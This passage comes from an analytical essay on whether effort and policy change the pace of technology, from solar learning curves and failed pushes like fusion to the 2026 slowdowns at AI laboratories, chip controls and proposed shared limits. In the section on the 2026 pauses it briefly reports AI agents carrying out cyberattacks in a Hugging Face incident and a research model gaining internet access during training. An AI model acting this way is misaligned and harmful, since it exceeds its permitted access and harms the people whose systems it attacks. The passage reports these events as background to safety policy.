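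Drago's other example is the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Nobody has walked there since 1972, so Apollo may have brought the first landing forward by more than half a century. But moon landings had no commercial buyers, and they ended when the government stopped paying for them. Solar panels, by contrast, had become cheap enough to sell in many places without subsidies.

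### Would costs have fallen anyway?

The case for subsidies assumes that production makes a technology cheaper. Falling prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same pattern. Costs may fall for unrelated reasons too, such as better materials from another industry. Suppose that cost falls by a percent a year whatever manufacturers do, in addition to the effect of experience:

ln C = constant − at − b ln x

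If cumulative output x grows at a steady rate g, then ln x rises by g every year and ln C, the log of cost, falls by a + bg, where a is the time trend and b is the learning effect. The data determine only this sum, not a and b separately. If a product's cost falls by 7 percent a year while its cumulative output grows by 22 percent, b may be 0.32 with no time trend, or the time trend may be 7 percent with no learning. In the second case, subsidizing sales would not lower the cost.

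*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts of solar panel prices based on Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, have only slightly narrower margins of error than forecasts based on time alone. It also suggests that the 20 percent learning rate in early studies of other products came from a biased sample.

Separating the two effects requires a product whose output did not grow steadily and whose buyers cared little about its price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found many such products in American war production. The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them in battle, and orders rose quickly and later fell. Ford, for example, began making an armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring,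 but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

They assembled three sets of data and estimated both effects in each. The learning rates below follow from their estimates of b.

| Data | Learning rate | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours per unit in 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
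| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven categories | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The results for contract prices are the least reliable, because the effect of experience disappears when each category is given its own time trend. Products also differed greatly, so a subsidy that works for one may fail for another. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas solar manufacturers kept changing theirs. Research may also have lowered costs, but there were no monthly figures for research on each product.

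Even the time trend doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had tried to hasten the technology. It includes everything that lowered costs other than increased production, such as new machinery and research in other industries, and the government paid for much of that in wartime.

To apply their result to the earlier example, suppose that cost takes 50 years to fall to 11 percent of its starting level when cumulative output grows 15 percent a year.

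| Share of that fall due to time alone | Years needed with 15% growth | Years needed with 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 21 |
| Half | 50 | 29 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

If half of the fall would have come anyway, faster growth still saves about 20 years. The objection reduces the estimated effect of subsidies by less than a third, unless the passage of time explains nearly all of the fall, and the wartime evidence counts against that.

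### Pushes that failed

In 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer and called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly quadrupled by 1980, before adjusting for inflation, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke, although earlier detection and better treatment also helped.

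The comparison between Nixon's cancer campaign and the atomic bomb project was misleading. In 1942 physicists knew which reaction they wanted and had a good idea of how to produce it. In 1971 biologists did not know which genes cause cancer, and they first identified a mutated cancer gene in human tumours in 1982. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the faulty protein behind one type of leukaemia, reached patients in 2001. Nixon could fund the search for such causes, but nobody could plan when they would be found.

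Controlled nuclear fusion is a less clear case. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control it within two decades, and no power plant runs on it yet. But governments rarely paid for the fastest programs. American officials drew up several plans in 1976, and the most expensive aimed for a demonstration plant by about 1990. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for one by the end of the century, but then let funding fall. With more money, researchers would probably have come closer to fusion power, though they might still have missed those dates. They understood turbulence in hot gases poorly, and the superconductors used in today's strongest fusion magnets were unknown until 1986.

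Wright's law is of little use until someone has built a first fusion plant, because there is no output to double. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies learning rates to parts such as magnets and lasers, which manufacturers can produce repeatedly. Repeated production could make a working plant cheaper, but the learning rates don't predict when anyone will have one.

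Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The government spent about $400 million on it over ten years. Its researchers built fast parallel machines designed for programs that draw conclusions from logical rules. Few companies wanted them, because ordinary computers, whose makers used Moore's law as a schedule, were improving so quickly that specialized ones soon lost their advantage. A bigger problem was that people had to write the rules by hand and could not anticipate enough of what a speaker might mean. Today's systems instead learn from huge amounts of text, using computing power that nobody had in 1982. The project also relied on a single approach and had no alternative. It did hasten spending in the United States and Britain, which started large computing programmes partly out of fear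 of Japan.

Money and urgency have not been enough to produce an HIV vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later there is still no effective vaccine, because the virus mutates rapidly and hides in the body's cells, and hardly anyone clears the infection naturally. By contrast, most people recover from COVID-19, which gave researchers good reason to think a vaccine could work.

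One test of a proposed push, suggested by these failures, is whether anyone has already shown on a small scale that the central idea works. Solar cells had produced electricity since 1954. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, before the Manhattan Project had spent most of its money. Nobody had a comparable demonstration of a general cure for cancer or a computer that understood ordinary speech. The test is imperfect because something that works in a laboratory may not scale up, and the demonstration itself may need a large investment, as it does for fusion.

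An effort that misses its goal can still produce what a later effort needs. BioNTech's founders were cancer researchers, and before 2020 their company worked mainly on using mRNA to treat cancer.

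## Who sets the pace of AI

AI developers have a working product whose sales help pay for the next version, which fusion researchers have never had. They are buying more chips every quarter, although several of their leaders now say progress should be slower.

### Chips and the money behind them

Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that the computing capacity companies add each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI popular and NVIDIA's H100 chip was new. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown faster than quarterly additions since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

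Most of this growth comes from decisions to spend more. If a dollar buys about 35 percent more computing each year, roughly the historical rate, spending has to grow about 1.85-fold a year for computing to grow 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add up, spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth. The rest comes from better chips, which chip companies also spent heavily to develop.

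Few companies make these decisions. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in that year's third quarter. Past that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, which gives lenders and shareholders more influence over the pace. If investors became cautious and growth in quarterly additions fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, they would take 5.7 years instead of 2.5 to reach ten times their present level. Competition pushes each company to spend, but a board can still approve a smaller budget.

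AI also improves when developers use their chips more efficiently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because these improvements were public, the loss of one laboratory would not have kept other developers from using them. The experiments used far less computing than leading laboratories do, and they did not test those laboratories' private methods.

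### A sudden fall in loss

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Developers judge the first stage by its loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

- N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text that the model has not seen before.
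- pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. In a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

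AI may have caused some of this by speeding up the research. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa uses this figure in an estimate summarized on METR's *Notes* page, and calculates that coding agents alone have probably made the company's researchers more than twice as productive.

In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research, and OpenAI then trained larger models on the chips that had become available in the meantime. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and reports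 Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

Other measures support gw's explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss data show a break while two broader indexes of capability do not. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer answers. A good part of the sevenfold figure therefore probably reflects one company catching up, and projecting that rate far into the future would be a mistake.

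OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining were also an unplanned test of what happens when progress on one input stalls. Its models still became much more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Once pretraining began to improve again, it improved quickly. A deliberate pause in pretraining alone might likewise delay AI by much less than the length of the pause.

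The pace also depends on what developers choose to train for. Epoch AI dates a general acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But it found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks.

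The acceleration also reached different companies at different times. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became roughly twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. One explanation raised in the comment is that both companies may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, the pace of frontier progress depended for a time on what one company had learned to do. But others soon followed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model within five months of OpenAI's first.

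### Pauses in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company in July. Senator Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, and he was correct at the time.

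In 2026 two of the leading developers did stop some of their work.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
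| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the cyberattacks by its agents in the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the work OpenAI paused included its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

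GPT-6 Astra was nevertheless on sale by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At about the same time, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A company short of chips has a commercial reason to train less for a while, so safety may not have been the only motive for considering a further slowdown.

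The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the containment and monitoring the company now uses during training. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

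The two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Customers may have waited about a month longer for a new Astra model. These delays were far shorter than the years-long delays to American nuclear plants.

Anthropic went further in November, without waiting for the verified slowdown by its rivals that it had mentioned earlier. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for such a close race, but Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues.

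Moving staff between teams may affect the pace of AI more than postponing one training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more. These moves reduce capability research while they last, though Anthropic describes its measures as experiments and could reverse them. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the measures, which suggests investors did not expect the plan to cost the company much.

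### How long a lone pause can last

Suppose the leading developer stops for d months while its nearest rival is m months behind and keeps its speed. The rival reaches each new capability m months after the leader would have, so the world waits for whichever of the two gets there first:

delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and m

The leader can delay the frontier by at most m months, however long it stops. A developer behind the leader doesn't directly affect the frontier by stopping, although it may relieve some of the pressure on the others.

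The assumption that the rival keeps its speed is the weak point. Followers learn from a leader's published research, and some train their models on its models' answers, a method called distillation. A follower can keep doing this until it catches up, but then it has nobody ahead to copy. Suppose the rival works at its old speed for m months and then at a fraction s of that speed. If the leader stops for good when a goal is g months away, the delay is

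m + g(1/s − 1)

The table assumes that the rival is three months behind.

| Rival's speed after it catches up | Delay to a goal 12 months away | Delay to a goal 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 110% of its old speed | 1.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 27 months |

The rival may speed up if it hires the leader's researchers or wins the leader's customers. But if the rival depended heavily on copying the leader, the leader's decision could delay a distant goal by much more than m.

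Estimates of m are rough. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Short gaps make Anthropic's sacrifice look larger, but other evidence also suggests that followers are fairly close.

Some of that evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap on cyber tasks. These figures don't measure m for a leading closed laboratory, whose nearest rival is usually another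 closed laboratory. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A follower that relies on distillation may also score well on familiar tests without being able to extend the frontier itself.

One American developer acting alone can therefore probably delay the frontier by no more than a few months. If every leading American developer stopped, the delay would last only until the best Chinese developer caught up, perhaps 6 to 12 months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. An American slowdown could provide one year, but two would probably require Chinese developers to slow down too or fall further behind.

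### Chip controls

American chip controls are meant to widen the gap. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using NVIDIA chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times reported the same month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

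If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. A Chinese developer that started nine months behind the leader and advanced at half its old speed would be 21 months behind after two years. That would give the American companies much more room to slow down together.

This is an optimistic estimate of the controls' effect. The forecast came from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. A company that releases models less often may also improve each one more. The controls could lead Chinese developers to find methods that need fewer chips, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. So far there is better evidence that chip controls can slow a particular follower than that they can slow AI as a whole.

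### Limits that developers would share

At the end of November Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. It has not decided where the first limit should be or what would count as passing.

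How much such a limit delays AI depends on how quickly safety research produces the safeguards. If developers would reach the limit in six months and the safeguards take 12, the delay is six months. If the safeguards take only four months, there is no delay. Developers would therefore have a reason to put more people on safety, but also to argue for a check that is easy to pass.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Companies already measure it, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a developer couldn't escape the limit just by training more efficiently. But nobody knows in advance what a model with a given perplexity will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

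Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan objected that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that laboratories could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit rises.

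The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious, since OpenAI's models improved through it while the company's pretraining stalled. It is an objection to using perplexity as the only measure, which OpenAI has not proposed. Gaming looks easier to reduce. For example, companies divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons of loss per token, but they could report loss per character instead. An outside body could also keep the test text secret.

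Amodei's November proposals depend less on a single number. Besides the waiting period for AI that improves AI, they would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a release, or even training inside the company.

Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched these proposals. In October Politico published a draft law that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft was considerably less demanding than the November essay. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that testers would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent.

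Parekh reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in endorsing Amodei's September plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which profits from faster spending on chips, disagreed. In a policy document, OpenAI now supports international standards on when and how development should slow or stop.

### Bills and talks

A law could bind American companies whether or not they trusted one another. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would make existing systems illegal. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that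 builds better AI. This ban would target the process most likely to shorten the time for later decisions, but officials would have to distinguish that process from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

Neither ban has become law, and both would apply only to companies under American jurisdiction. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a complete American halt would delay the frontier by no more than the 6 to 12 months by which they trail American developers. A longer delay would require an agreement with China or much tighter chip controls.

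In September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI as well as the hotline for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

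None of this limits how much AI either country trains, so it has not yet delayed anything. But governments need some channel for discussing a slowdown before they can negotiate one, and these two had no regular dialogue on AI in 2023.

### The case for speed

The Trump administration's main argument for speed is that the United States must stay ahead of China. In November, Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes any form of robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

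The administration has a point that a long one-sided pause could use up the whole American lead. A short pause would use up much less of it. If every leading American company delayed its work by six weeks while China kept its pace, the United States would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The administration also treats the pace as at least partly under human control. It uses chip rules to slow Chinese developers, and when it objects to regulation at home, it assumes that regulation would slow American ones.

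The other argument for speed is that more people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes in the September essay of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

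That is a very large loss, but the world has about 8.3 billion people, so on a simple count of lives a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits and harms, and it depends on developers using the year to make AI safer, as Amodei now thinks they could.
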